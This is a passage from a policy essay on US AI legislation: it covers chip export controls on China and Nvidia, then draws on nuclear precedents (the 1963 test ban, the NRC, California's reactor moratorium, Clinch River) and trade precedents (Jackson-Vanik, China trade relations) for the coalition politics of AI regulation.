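The affair more likely affected the last stage, when negotiators decide what stays in the defense bill. GAIN AI had got further than the 2026 bills, since the Senate had passed it, but Nvidia and the White House still killed it in those negotiations. A year later, Nvidia's chief executive was answering questions about China before Congress, and few politicians would have wanted to be seen doing his company a favor. Scott's announcement fits this explanation. Faisal reported that he made it shortly before the December 3 hearing began. Huang's testimony therefore did not persuade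 him, but three weeks of news about the affair might have.

Scott may have had other reasons for his decision. Nvidia had less to lose than in 2025 because it was already telling investors to expect no revenue from China. Republicans also knew that Democrats would control both chambers in January and might write a longer ban. Most likely, the bills would have had a serious chance without the affair, and the affair made a repeat of 2025 harder.

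Senators voted in early December to subpoena Lutnick if he skipped a December 17 hearing about Nvidia's chips in China, according to Paktechstan.

### Do controls help China's chipmakers?

Nvidia's best argument is that Chinese companies will buy Huawei's chips if they cannot buy American ones, and that Huawei will use the money to improve. The research firm Bernstein predicts that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market will fall from about 40 percent in 2025 to about 8 percent by the end of 2026, while Huawei's rises to about 50 percent, according to Mills.

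Those market shares don't prove Nvidia's argument, because Huawei's share can rise even if it makes no more chips. Suppose Chinese companies buy 100 units of computing power: 40 from Nvidia, 30 from Huawei and 30 from other Chinese firms. If Nvidia's sales then fall to 5 and the others' stay the same, Huawei's share rises from 30 percent to 46 percent. China would get about a third less new computing power, which is what the hawks want. Testing Nvidia's argument requires knowing how much faster Huawei's production grows because of the controls.

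It is unclear whether China would slow its own chipmaking if it could buy American chips, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would order the administration to determine this. Beijing's behavior suggests it would not, since it discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips even when Washington allowed them. China appears to want its own chip industry regardless of who will sell to it.

Controls could still help Huawei by guaranteeing it customers. The MATCH Act is meant to address this, because Huawei cannot serve many of those customers if its manufacturers lack good chipmaking machines. The Dutch and Japanese governments are therefore important to the policy, although Congress usually discusses it as a dispute with Nvidia.

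### Smuggling, renting and workstation chips

Chinese companies can also get around the controls. Huang acknowledged at the hearing that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Trackers would make smuggling riskier, but a determined smuggler might disable them, and inspectors would still have to follow up when a chip disappeared.

Renting chips is harder to stop because they don't have to enter China. As introduced, the AI OVERWATCH Act would require a license to ship chips to a Chinese company's own data center in Malaysia, for example, but not to a Malaysian company that planned to rent them to Chinese customers. Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, has since backed language to restrict such remote access. The administration's November rule also addresses remote access, but a later administration could repeal it.

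The bill may leave another gap, because the introduced text exempts chips not designed or marketed for data centers. In September, China's industry ministry reportedly asked Alibaba and ByteDance how many of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 chips they planned to buy. Nvidia sells these chips for professional workstations, but a company short of computing power could install thousands of them in a data center.

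The controls can still work despite these gaps. Smuggled chips cost more and come without the manufacturer's support, and companies that rent computing power abroad can lose access suddenly. Hawks would still consider the controls a success if they cut China's computing power by half instead of by nine-tenths.

### Is this a safety measure?

None of the three bills would require an American company to test a model, report an accident or delay a release. They might also give American developers more chips. Suppose TSMC can make ten million advanced chips a year for Nvidia, and Chinese companies would have bought one million of them. While demand exceeds supply, a ban sends that million to other buyers, many of them American. The world's supply of AI chips stays the same, but the companies at the frontier get more of it. That does little for someone who fears superintelligence from any country.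 McGuire disagrees, because he thinks a longer lead over China would give the United States time to test its own models properly.

Warren wants limits on AI development, but the bill she introduced with Banks would order the government to write a plan for winning the AI race. Skeptics who vote for it would be endorsing the argument boosters most often use against domestic regulation, that the United States must win that race.

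Chip controls could still reduce some risks, regardless of what Congress requires of American companies. China's best models are open-weight, so anyone who downloads one can strip out its safeguards. If a chip shortage delays those models by several months, hospitals and banks have longer to prepare for the attacks the models make possible.

The Chip Security Act may be the most useful of the three to people worried about AI in general. If the United States and China ever agreed to limit the training of powerful models, each would need to know where the other kept its chips. The act would give companies practice at tracking chips, although China would be unlikely to accept trackers that only Washington could read. Trackers also cannot show whether a chip is training a dangerous model or running a chatbot, so inspectors would need other ways to check.

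## Nuclear precedents: the test ban, reactors and the states

American and Soviet negotiators argued about inspectors for almost five years. In 1963, their governments agreed to ban only the nuclear tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Senators who feared radioactive fallout and senators who wanted better nuclear weapons both voted for the treaty. Nuclear power later led to other unlikely alliances in Congress and among the states. People who disagree about AI now draw opposite lessons from the history of nuclear power.

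### The Limited Test Ban Treaty

In 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific that was about 1,000 times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. Fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and contributed to one man's death. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 American, Soviet and British atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which developed American nuclear weapons, denied that the tests harmed anyone's health, although its own studies had raised questions about contaminated food. A 2001 government study tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

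Supporters of a ban had different reasons. Activists wanted to stop the fallout. President Dwight Eisenhower wanted to improve the country's image, complaining in 1954 that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". John F. Kennedy wanted to stop more countries, above all China, from getting the bomb. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, wanted to keep testing everywhere, and argued in April 1963 that the United States could not otherwise stay ahead.

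The talks stalled over underground tests, which can look like earthquakes. The United States first wanted about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory and later considered as few as five, but Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would accept only two or three. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. U.S. Air Force analysts had also overestimated how many small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union, which made cheating look harder to catch than it was. Their work was so secret that it took several years for anyone to find the error. If a government classifies its tests of AI models, errors in those tests could also go unnoticed for years.

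In 1959 AEC chairman John McCone, who wanted to keep testing, suggested banning tests in the atmosphere and allowing them underground. The secretary of state told him this was politically impossible. Four years later his proposal was the basis of the treaty, which also banned tests underwater and in space. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections.

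The Joint Chiefs could still have sunk the treaty in the Senate. They supported it in August 1963 on condition that the government adopt four safeguards, which they list in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*:

- an aggressive program of underground tests
- modern weapons laboratories that could keep good scientists
- readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere quickly
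- better ways to detect Soviet violations.

They worried most that "euphoria" in the West would make voters less willing to pay for defense. They also saw an advantage unrelated to fallout, since the treaty might widen the split between the Soviet Union and China.

Senate leaders Mike Mansfield, a Democrat, and Everett Dirksen, a Republican, asked Kennedy to put his position in writing. Kennedy's *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views on the Nuclear Test* (1963) gave eight assurances, including that the United States would pursue underground testing vigorously and maintain strong weapons laboratories. Two weeks later, the Senate approved the treaty 80–19, 14 votes more than the required two-thirds.

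### What hawks charge for their support

Kennedy's assurances resemble the concessions a president makes to win hawks' support for a treaty. *The Ratification Premium*, by Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, considers a president who would like to cut weapons whether or not the other side keeps its word. When he tells senators that a treaty is safe, they learn little, because he would say so anyway. They learn more when a hawkish colleague who has seen the intelligence supports it, even if the president won her support with military spending elsewhere.

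Suppose this senator thinks an unsafe treaty would do the country 10 points of harm and a safe one only 1, and the president offers her a weapons program worth 4 points. She will endorse the treaty if it is safe and oppose it if it isn't, so her colleagues can trust her even though they know about the offer. If the program were worth 12 points, she would endorse the treaty either way, and her colleagues couldn't learn from her endorsement whether it was safe.

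Kreps and colleagues tested the idea on later treaties. Barack Obama won approval for the New START treaty with Russia by agreeing to modernize the American nuclear arsenal, while George W. Bush had not needed such a deal for his arms treaty.

Warren faces the same problem with AI testing that Obama faced with nuclear arms control. She wants limits on AI development anyway, so she can't easily persuade a hawk that testing wouldn't hurt the American lead. Cotton could, but he might want more money for military AI in return. Skeptics would then have to decide whether to accept that spending in exchange for a testing law.

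### What the test ban changed

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere under the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The treaty outlasted the Soviet Union and now has 124 members, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. The worst of the fallout was over, although France and China never signed the treaty and together conducted more than 70 atmospheric tests after 1963.

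The Limited Test Ban Treaty did not stop the arms race. Underground testing increased after the treaty, as Gerber (2023) notes in *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty*, and continued for three decades. Burr and Montford argue that the treaty even helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. Kennedy had openly assured senators in his *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963) that the treaty "does not halt American nuclear progress".

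The euphoria that the Joint Chiefs feared seems to have hurt the test ban movement more than it hurt the military. The movement lost its best argument when the fallout stopped, and it revived only as the Cold War ended. In 1996 diplomats finished negotiating a treaty to ban all nuclear tests, but the Senate has never approved it.

An AI law that covered only public releases could have similar results. Companies would make their public models safer, voters would worry less, and the riskiest work would continue inside the companies. The Obernolte–Trahan draft tried to avoid this by requiring developers to explain how they manage the dangers of using models internally.

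### Separating promotion from safety

The federal government had a monopoly on nuclear technology until 1954, when Congress let private companies own reactors. Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage the new industry and to license its plants. It later limited how much companies would have to pay after an accident.

In 1974 Congress split the AEC, giving the promotion of nuclear power to a research agency that soon became part of the Energy Department, and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A Senate report expressed concern that the regulator had been biased toward nuclear power. But the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development* (1983) describes the law as carefully written to avoid any antinuclear sentiment. People could therefore support the split whether they wanted more reactors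 or fewer, and it has lasted for more than 50 years.

The Commerce Department now has a similar conflict of interest because it promotes American exports and also houses the center that tests AI models. H.R. 9363, which the House Science Committee approved 29–0, would make that arrangement permanent.

### California's economic argument

California stopped new reactors in 1976, three years before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. That June, voters rejected Proposition 15, which would have restricted nuclear plants on safety grounds. The legislature had passed milder laws as an alternative, and these took effect after the vote. One barred new plants until the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of nuclear waste permanently.

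The waste was expensive as well as dangerous. Power companies kept used fuel in pools beside their reactors. If the pools filled, the reactors would have to shut down and the state would need to get its electricity elsewhere.

Two power companies sued, and the Reagan administration supported them. About 30 states supported California, including Wyoming, Mississippi and Oklahoma. Missouri's brief listed John Ashcroft, later George W. Bush's attorney general. Whether or not these states shared California's doubts about nuclear power, they had their own reasons to keep Washington from deciding which power plants they built. Republican state officials likewise had their own reasons to fight the moratorium on state AI laws.

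The companies made three arguments in the U.S. Supreme Court, and lost on all of them in April 1983.

| The companies' argument | The Court's answer |
|---|---|
| Only the federal government may regulate nuclear power | It alone regulates radiation safety, but states decide whether they need a plant and what they can afford |
| The NRC had decided that building reactors was safe enough | The NRC allowed companies to build but didn't order them to, so they could obey both governments |
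| Congress wanted to promote nuclear power | It did, but not "at all costs" |

The first answer depended on the wording of federal law. The 1954 act preserved state authority over the generation and sale of electricity, and a 1959 amendment let states regulate for purposes "other than protection against radiation hazards". California could therefore ban reactors on economic grounds, but not over the risk of a meltdown.

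The state's motive therefore mattered, but the justices declined to investigate it. They noted that legislators often vote for the same bill for different reasons, and that California could have refused each plant separately on economic grounds. They accepted the state's explanation, which a legislative report supported by calling the waste problem "largely economic". Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by John Paul Stevens, agreed with the result but would also have let states ban reactors because of safety fears.

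Congress had an earlier chance to settle the dispute. In April 1982 the Senate adopted, without debate, an amendment declaring that a new federal waste program satisfied laws like California's. The House removed it, and its bill's manager said this would "insure that there be no preemption". No power company has started building a reactor in California since.

The Court returned to the question of motive in 2019, when it upheld Virginia's ban on uranium mining. SCOTUSblog's *Virginia's moratorium on uranium mining is not pre-empted* describes a split into three groups of three. Neil Gorsuch, Clarence Thomas and Brett Kavanaugh wanted courts to ignore a state's motives altogether. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan upheld the ban without going that far. John Roberts, Stephen Breyer and Samuel Alito would have struck it down as a disguised safety rule. Rassenfoss (2021) observes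 in *Unstable Elements* that preemption law has created such unlikely alliances before.

### Could states do the same to data centers?

State rules on what data centers pay for electricity rest on the same traditional powers as California's moratorium. If Congress gave a federal agency sole control of AI safety, states could probably still make a data center pay for new power lines or deny it a building permit, as long as the federal law didn't forbid this. Skeptics negotiating over preemption should therefore ask for a sentence like the one in the 1954 act. Boosters would give up little on model safety by agreeing, though companies that want data centers built quickly might object.

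State legislators would also have to be careful about the reasons they gave. If they blocked data centers to slow down dangerous AI, companies could argue that the state was indirectly regulating safety. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez openly present their proposed federal moratorium as leverage for AI rules. A state law justified in the same terms might be harder to defend in court than one justified only by electricity bills.

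But California's moratorium on new reactors did more than any state's data center rules can, because it meant Californians would not live near new reactors or pay for them. A company that can't build a data center in one state can train its model in another and sell it in both. State rules on costs may make AI more expensive and protect people from higher bills, but they won't make a model safer.

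### The military exemption

The Navy and the Energy Department jointly run the program for reactors on Navy submarines and aircraft carriers, and they oversee its safety themselves, without NRC licensing. The test ban similarly left weapons development to the military and the AEC. In 1965 Congress barred state and local governments from regulating the AEC's own activities, after a court let a municipality block power lines that the agency needed.

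Exemptions like these remove one of the hawks' main reasons to oppose a safety law. The exempt activity can still be safe. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the Navy's nuclear program, was famously strict about safety, and his sailors slept near the reactors. The AEC was much less careful with fallout, which mostly landed on people who had no say in the tests.

Military AI that runs a ship's engine would be like Rickover's reactors, because its users would be the first to suffer if it failed. AI that watches civilians or picks targets would be more like the bomb tests. If skeptics have to accept a military exemption, they have more reason to insist on outside oversight of surveillance and targeting than of maintenance or logistics.

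### The Clinch River breeder reactor

Fiscal conservatives and environmentalists worked together to stop the Clinch River breeder reactor in Tennessee. A breeder reactor produces more fuel than it uses, in the form of plutonium. The government planned the reactor because it expected a boom in nuclear power to cause a uranium shortage.

By 1982 the shortage looked very unlikely. The Energy Department expected uranium to cost $48 a pound in 1995, while studies found that breeder reactors would not be economical until uranium cost at least $120 a pound. The government had already spent more than $1 billion on the reactor. Finishing it would cost another $2.6 billion by the department's estimate, or as much as $7.5 billion if the total included items such as interest, according to Science's *Perils of Clinch River* (1982).

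Environmentalists feared accidents at the Clinch River Breeder Reactor and thought terrorists or foreign governments could turn the plutonium into bombs. President Jimmy Carter had tried to stop the project, calling it "premature, technically outmoded, and unnecessary" in a statement published by the American Presidency Project as *Clinch River Breeder Reactor*. The conservative Heritage Foundation and the National Taxpayers Union joined the opposition because they thought the project wasted money.

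People in Washington also said that conservatives wanted to kill the breeder reactor, planned for Tennessee, to punish the state's senator Howard Baker, the majority leader, for supporting a tax increase. Henry Sokolski, a Senate aide who had worked at Heritage, gave the waste of money as his main reason but did not deny the grudge. He believed that ending the project would help the nuclear industry by removing an embarrassment, and he said that clever opponents of nuclear power would keep it going for a few more years.

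The project's supporters increasingly appealed to national security, arguing that other countries were developing breeders and that the United States must not fall behind. This argument weakened when West German funding collapsed and the French program ran into financial trouble. AI skeptics cannot answer the same argument as easily, because Chinese developers are keeping up.

The votes were close for years. In 1981 the Senate voted 48–46 to kill an amendment that would have halved the project's funding, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor* (1981). The League recorded that the House voted 217–196 against the breeder in December 1982 and that the Senate then restored its funding 49–48. The chambers compromised by funding engineering and site preparation but not new construction, and the League considered the matter unfinished. In October 1983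 the Senate voted 56–40 to cut off funding, which ended the project. In its *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor* (1983), the League counted this as a victory after years of work.

This was a blocking coalition, so its members never had to agree about nuclear power. Sokolski, for example, hoped to make the industry healthier, while many of his allies wanted to get rid of it. The alliance could also re-form against new targets. Environmentalists and fiscal conservatives combined again in 1995 to end nuclear research programs, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995).

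Opponents could stop Clinch River because it needed money from Congress every year. AI companies raise most of their money from private investors, so denying them federal funds would not stop them. The same alliance could still form against subsidies, such as federal loans or tax breaks for data centers. Free-market conservatives who oppose regulating AI models might also vote against subsidizing the companies that build them.

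### The return of support

In 2024, forty-five years after Three Mile Island, Congress passed the ADVANCE Act to make reactors easier to build. The vote was 393–13 in the House and 88–2 in the Senate, according to Sidley's *Environmental Update* (2024). Nucleation Capital's *ADVANCE Act of 2024* names the act's main sponsors as Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, and two Democrats, Tom Carper of Delaware and Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island. Many Democrats had come to support nuclear power because it produces electricity without warming the climate. Hawks could support the act's section on "American Nuclear Leadership", which covers reactor exports and work with other countries.

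Even with so much support, the ADVANCE Act's sponsors needed a larger bill to get it passed. The House attached it to a popular measure on grants for fire departments, a step that the American Nuclear Society's *Senate passes nuclear ADVANCE Act; bill heads to Biden* calls "a legislative move to secure votes".

The act reduced licensing fees and aimed to speed up reviews. Its most disputed provision gave the NRC a year to rewrite its mission statement. The agency now had to regulate efficiently, in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society, Utility Dive reported. Ted Nordhaus of the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favors nuclear power, predicted that in five years people would remember only this provision of the law, according to Axios' *What ADVANCE means for nuclear* (2024).

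Congress told the NRC, a safety regulator, to consider the harm of being too careful, though it did not recreate the AEC, since the NRC still does not promote nuclear power or build reactors. Supporters of an AI safety agency should expect the same pressure to weigh caution against its harms, because Congress can change an agency's purpose decades after creating it. No president has yet opposed the ADVANCE Act. Biden signed it, and Trump, who took office six months later, ordered the NRC in 2025 to approve reactors faster.

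### Which lesson for AI?

The nuclear story appeals to opponents of AI rules because it seems to show a country giving up a useful technology out of fear. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Leave your AI panic next to yesterday's nuclear power opposition* cites a newsletter's claim that regulation raised the cost of nuclear energy ninefold and that the country then approved no new plants for 30 years. The article says America deliberately gave up its nuclear dominance to China and warns that restrictions on data centers could do the same for AI.

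An article in Just Security attributes the decline of nuclear power to accidents that frightened the public. More than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power in the early 1970s, but nearly two-thirds opposed it by 1984. The article cites an analysis that associated the Three Mile Island accident with a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, countries were over 90 percent less likely to build reactors. The article concludes that light oversight now could prevent an AI disaster that would lead to much heavier rules later. It recommends expert government testing, a central system for reporting incidents, and plans for responding to a crisis.

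Both accounts leave out much of the economics. Demand for energy was collapsing in 1982, and the League of Conservation Voters said projected demand for nuclear plants had fallen 90 percent. Power companies would have built fewer reactors even if regulators had been lenient and nothing had gone wrong. Three Mile Island also can't explain California's moratorium, which came before the accident.

Three Mile Island also weakens the argument for early rules, because the accident happened in a heavily regulated industry, five years after Congress created an independent safety regulator. Early rules prevent a disaster only if they address the danger that causes it. Incident reporting may therefore be the best of Just Security's proposals, because regulators would learn which dangers they had missed.

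The two lessons are compatible, since people may overreact to an accident that better rules could have prevented. A booster who believes the story about panic therefore has a reason to accept some delay to avoid the accident. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of an AI disaster that sets the American industry back ten years, and testing reduces the chance to 15 percent. Testing then saves six months of progress on average, so it is worthwhile even for someone who cares only about speed if it delays the industry by less than that in total. Boosters and safety advocates disagree mainly about these numbers, which nobody knows.

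China hawks sometimes draw another lesson. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025), by two FDD scholars, praises the 1954 act for putting nuclear power under one federal regulator and letting companies develop it. But the act is a poor precedent for preempting every state AI law, because it left states enough power to stop new reactors. Congress also later split up the single regulator.

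### Where the comparison fails

A similar bargain over AI would be harder to enforce, because no instrument can show from far away what a data center is being used to train. Distant instruments can detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, so Kennedy could tell the Senate that the treaty covered only tests that the United States could police.

The government also controlled nuclear technology before companies did. It made the first reactors and bombs, and anyone who wanted nuclear material later needed a license from the Atomic Energy Commission. Private companies built today's leading AI models, and officials are now trying to gain control of them. Reactor fuel is hard to obtain and dangerous to move, while a thief can copy a stolen model any number of times. Data centers are the part of the AI industry most like nuclear power, since they are large, expensive and easy for neighbors to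 oppose.

Nuclear power also developed slowly enough for courts and legislatures to keep up. The lawsuit over California's moratorium lasted about five years, and reactors changed little in that time. If AI capabilities keep doubling every four months, as in the studies McGuire cites, they would double about 15 times during a lawsuit that long.

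## Trade precedents: from Jackson-Vanik to TikTok

Hawks and populists have repeatedly opposed business and the White House over trade. In 1974 they helped pass the Jackson-Vanik amendment, which tied trade with the Soviet Union to emigration. They lost a vote on trade with China in 2000 but won passage of several laws aimed at China from 2018 on. In 2024 they helped pass a TikTok law that two presidents then declined to enforce.

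### The coalition behind Jackson-Vanik

In August 1972 the Soviet Union began charging educated citizens who wanted to emigrate for their schooling. The fees could reach tens of thousands of dollars and fell mainly on Jews hoping to leave for Israel or the United States, as Pregelj explains in *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment* (2005). Richard Nixon was then negotiating a trade agreement with Moscow as part of détente, his policy of easing the Cold War. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, thought détente was a mistake. He proposed that unless communist countries let their people leave, the United States should deny them government credit and the ordinary tariff rates that most trading partners paid. Representative Charles Vanik of Ohio led the effort in the House.

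Jackson and his allies had different aims. Jewish organizations wanted to help Jews leave the Soviet Union. The AFL-CIO, the main labor federation, had a fiercely anti-communist leader and also wanted fewer imports, according to Binyamini's *Henry “Scoop” Jackson and the Jewish Cold Warriors* (2022). Jackson wanted to obstruct détente. His aide Richard Perle first drafted a version of the amendment that would have hindered the trade deal without mentioning emigration, according to Perkovich's *U.S. Can Aid Soviet Jews by Lifting a Dubious Law* (1988).

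Perkovich points out that hawks could hardly lose. Jackson could claim a victory for human rights if Moscow let Jews emigrate, and if it refused, the trade deal would die, which would please both him and the unions. Jewish organizations would gain only if Moscow gave in.

In April 1973, Nixon tried to split the coalition by inviting 15 Jewish leaders to the White House, where he told them, "You'll save more Jews my way." The leaders valued their access to the president, which most of their members lacked, and some were major Republican donors. Their statement afterward did not mention the amendment. Local activists revolted, and more than 100 Jews in the Soviet Union signed a letter urging American Jews to stand firm. Within two weeks, the leaders had endorsed the amendment. When Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, pressed them again that fall, Jackson threatened to tell their members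 if they backed away.

Companies couldn't stop the amendment either. Korey's *Jackson-Vanik*, a sympathetic history by a participant in the campaign, reports that the National Association of Manufacturers arranged a lunch for Soviet officials and congressmen, and that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, personally described the prospects for trade to 40 American executives. In December 1973 the House voted 319–80 to deny credits to countries that restricted emigration.

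Jackson's amendment was part of a larger trade bill that Nixon wanted. His aides had to consider whether he should veto "a very good trade reform bill" to protect détente, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. Nixon resigned before he had to choose, and Gerald Ford signed the bill in January 1975.

### A condition with a yearly waiver

The Jackson-Vanik amendment denied trade benefits to a communist country if it stopped its citizens from emigrating or charged them more than a nominal tax to leave. The president could waive this condition if he told Congress that a waiver would promote freer emigration and that the country had given assurances about its emigration practices. The waiver lapsed every July unless he recommended renewing it, and Congress could vote to cancel the renewal.

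Jackson-Vanik originally let either chamber of Congress cancel a waiver's renewal alone. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled such vetoes unconstitutional, so in 1990 Congress changed the law to require a resolution passed by both chambers, which the president could veto. Opponents of a waiver then needed two-thirds of each chamber to override a presidential veto. Pregelj found that presidents had granted waivers to 25 countries by 2005 and that Congress had never blocked a renewal.

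### Did it help people leave?

In October 1974 Kissinger and Jackson exchanged letters setting out a bargain. Moscow would stop harassing people who applied to leave, and Jackson would accept a waiver, with 60,000 emigrants a year as his benchmark. The Soviet foreign minister privately rejected this account of Moscow's promises in a letter that Kissinger did not show to the Senate.

Another amendment in Congress would limit what Moscow got in return by capping new American credits to the Soviet Union at $300 million over four years. Moscow wanted more than $1 billion over three. Korey says Jewish organizations did not know about the cap. Soviet leaders publicly denied having given any assurances, and in January 1975 they canceled the trade agreement.

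| Year | Jews who left the Soviet Union | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 34,733 | Congress was debating the amendment |
| 1975 | 13,221 | The amendment had become law |
| 1979 | 51,320 | Moscow wanted the Senate to approve an arms treaty |
| 1986 | About 1,000 | Relations had been poor for years |
| 1990 | 213,000 | Mikhail Gorbachev had eased emigration |

Perkovich thinks these numbers show that the amendment backfired and that emigration rose when Moscow wanted arms control. He admits that war in the Middle East and higher Soviet oil earnings, which reduced Moscow's need for American money, contributed to the fall in emigration before 1975, among other things. According to JTA, supporters say the amendment helped free tens of thousands of people because it was the clearest sign of America's commitment to free emigration. The 1979 peak fits either view, since the two governments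 were also discussing a waiver that year.

The best evidence for the amendment comes from before it passed. Moscow stopped collecting the education tax while Congress was still debating, and The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, suggests that Soviet leaders made such concessions to prevent its passage. Once Congress had passed the amendment and Moscow had withdrawn from the trade deal, Soviet leaders had less reason to make further concessions. The hawks had blocked the trade they disliked, but far fewer Jews were emigrating.

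### Why it lasted until 2012

In 1994 Bill Clinton declared that Russia was complying fully with the Jackson-Vanik amendment. By 2002 the National Conference on Soviet Jewry, which had helped draft the amendment, supported releasing Russia from it. But only Congress could do that, and members kept finding new reasons to wait.

George W. Bush promised Vladimir Putin in November 2001 that he would get the Jackson-Vanik restriction lifted. The following March, Russia banned American poultry, which 38 states exported to it, and senators from those states lost enthusiasm for lifting the restriction. They included Joe Biden, whose state, Delaware, was a major producer. Russia then opposed the Iraq war. The economist Anders Aslund called the amendment one of the laws "with which Congress can irritate the administration", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Reassessing the Jackson-Vanik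 Amendment*.

The amendment also survived because it did little harm. Russian goods faced ordinary tariffs throughout these years, so American companies had no urgent need for repeal. That changed in August 2012, when Russia joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members must give one another permanent normal trade terms. Exporters in every other member country could now benefit from Russia's concessions, as a Republican sponsor complained in the Congressional Record's *Russia and Moldova Jackson-Vanik Repeal* (2012).

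In June, Senator John McCain and others had already demanded that Congress pass the Magnitsky Act in return for lifting the amendment. The act punished Russian officials for human rights abuses and was named after a lawyer who had died in a Moscow jail. The White House preferred a bill that dealt only with trade, and business groups worried about linking the two, The Moscow Times (2012) reported. Congress combined them anyway. The House passed the bill 365–43 and the Senate 92–4, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Russia Trade Bill Passes Senate on 92-4 Vote*.

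The original amendment still applied to eight other countries, including Cuba and Kazakhstan, in December 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment and Permanent Normal Trade Relations* (2023). A law without an end date stays in force until a majority votes to repeal it, whereas supporters of the proposed Blackwell chip ban would have to win another vote to keep it beyond 18 months.

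### The defeat of 2000

China received its first waiver in 1979, and renewals attracted little attention until the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The House voted to cancel the waiver in each of the next three years, but the Senate never agreed. In 1992 both chambers passed two bills restricting China's trade status. President George H.W. Bush vetoed them, and the Senate upheld his vetoes.

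Clinton at first made renewal of China's trade status depend on human rights, then dropped the conditions in 1994. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Milestone but Not ‘End of the Story’*, his reversal destroyed the middle ground. Democrats close to business followed him and supported renewal without conditions. Democrats close to labor, such as Nancy Pelosi, had voted for renewal with conditions but now voted to revoke the status. The coalition had lost the members who wanted to pressure China without ending normal trade.

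In 2000 Clinton, Republican leaders and big business asked Congress to make China's trade status permanent, since China was about to join the WTO. Unions fought the bill alongside human rights, veterans and environmental groups and some conservative Christians, according to Baptist Press. Bernie Sanders, then a House member, cited the American Legion's security objections. Salon (2000) described a House divided between corporate and populist ideals, where the usual labels of left and right no longer applied.

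The House passed the bill 237–197 on May 24. Republicans supported it 164–57, while Democrats opposed it 138–73, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Final Vote Results for Roll Call 228* (2000). The bill would have failed if 20 supporters had voted against it. Public Citizen, part of the losing coalition, pointed to a Harris poll in which 79 percent of Americans opposed the policy.

The losing side had weaknesses that Jackson's coalition did not. American companies expected far more from China's market than they had from the Soviet Union's. Many Republicans who distrusted Beijing also believed that trade would open China up, and even Christian conservatives were divided over trade. Speaker Dennis Hastert praised China for receiving American missionaries. The losing side was also defending an annual review in which Congress had never revoked China's normal trade status, so its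 opponents could call the review an empty ritual.

Opponents of permanent normal trade relations (PNTR) with China lost the House vote but got a commission to monitor human rights in China and a task force on goods made with forced labor, according to LaRocque's *House of Representatives Passes China PNTR Bill*.

### What the China shock changed

In "The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment" (2016), the economists Justin Pierce and Peter Schott linked the end of the annual waiver to American job losses. The 2000 law barely changed the tariffs China actually paid, but it removed the danger that average tariffs on Chinese goods would jump from about 4 percent to 37 percent if Congress canceled the waiver. The American industries that this threat had protected most lost the most jobs afterward. The same industries in Europe, which had never made such a threat, did not show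 this pattern.

A small annual risk can deter investors for a long time. If a company saw a 5 percent chance each year that Congress would end China's trade status, it would expect about a 40 percent chance over a decade. Few companies would build a factory in China to supply American stores with that much risk.

"The China Syndrome" (2013), by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, found that local areas whose industries competed most with Chinese imports had higher unemployment and lower wages. It attributed about a quarter of the decline in American manufacturing employment from 1990 to 2007 to these imports. Autor, Hanson, Daron Acemoglu and others later estimated the total loss from Chinese import competition at 2 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011.

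Robert Feenstra and Akira Sasahara calculated in 2018 that growing American exports to the world had created more jobs than Chinese imports had destroyed. The research doesn't show that trade made the country as a whole poorer, but the new jobs were often in other places and needed different skills, so they did little to help laid-off workers in a North Carolina furniture town. The losses gave populists in both parties a reason to distrust the business leaders and presidents who had promised that everyone would gain.

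Hawks and companies changed their minds for other reasons. Chinese hackers stole trade secrets, Beijing pressed foreign companies to share their technology, and state-backed investors bought American startups. By 2018, many executives who had lobbied for the 2000 law no longer wanted to defend Beijing.

### The laws of 2018 and 2021

In August 2018 Trump signed a defense bill that contained two major measures to control technology. One strengthened the government committee that reviews foreign investments, letting it examine some small stakes in sensitive companies as well as full takeovers. The other gave export controls a permanent legal basis. For most of the previous two decades, presidents had kept those controls in force by declaring a national emergency every year.

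Companies negotiated over the text instead of trying to defeat the bill. An early draft would have let the investment committee review American companies' joint ventures abroad. IBM and others objected, and Congress left those deals to export controls. The final defense bill passed 359–54 in the House and 87–10 in the Senate.

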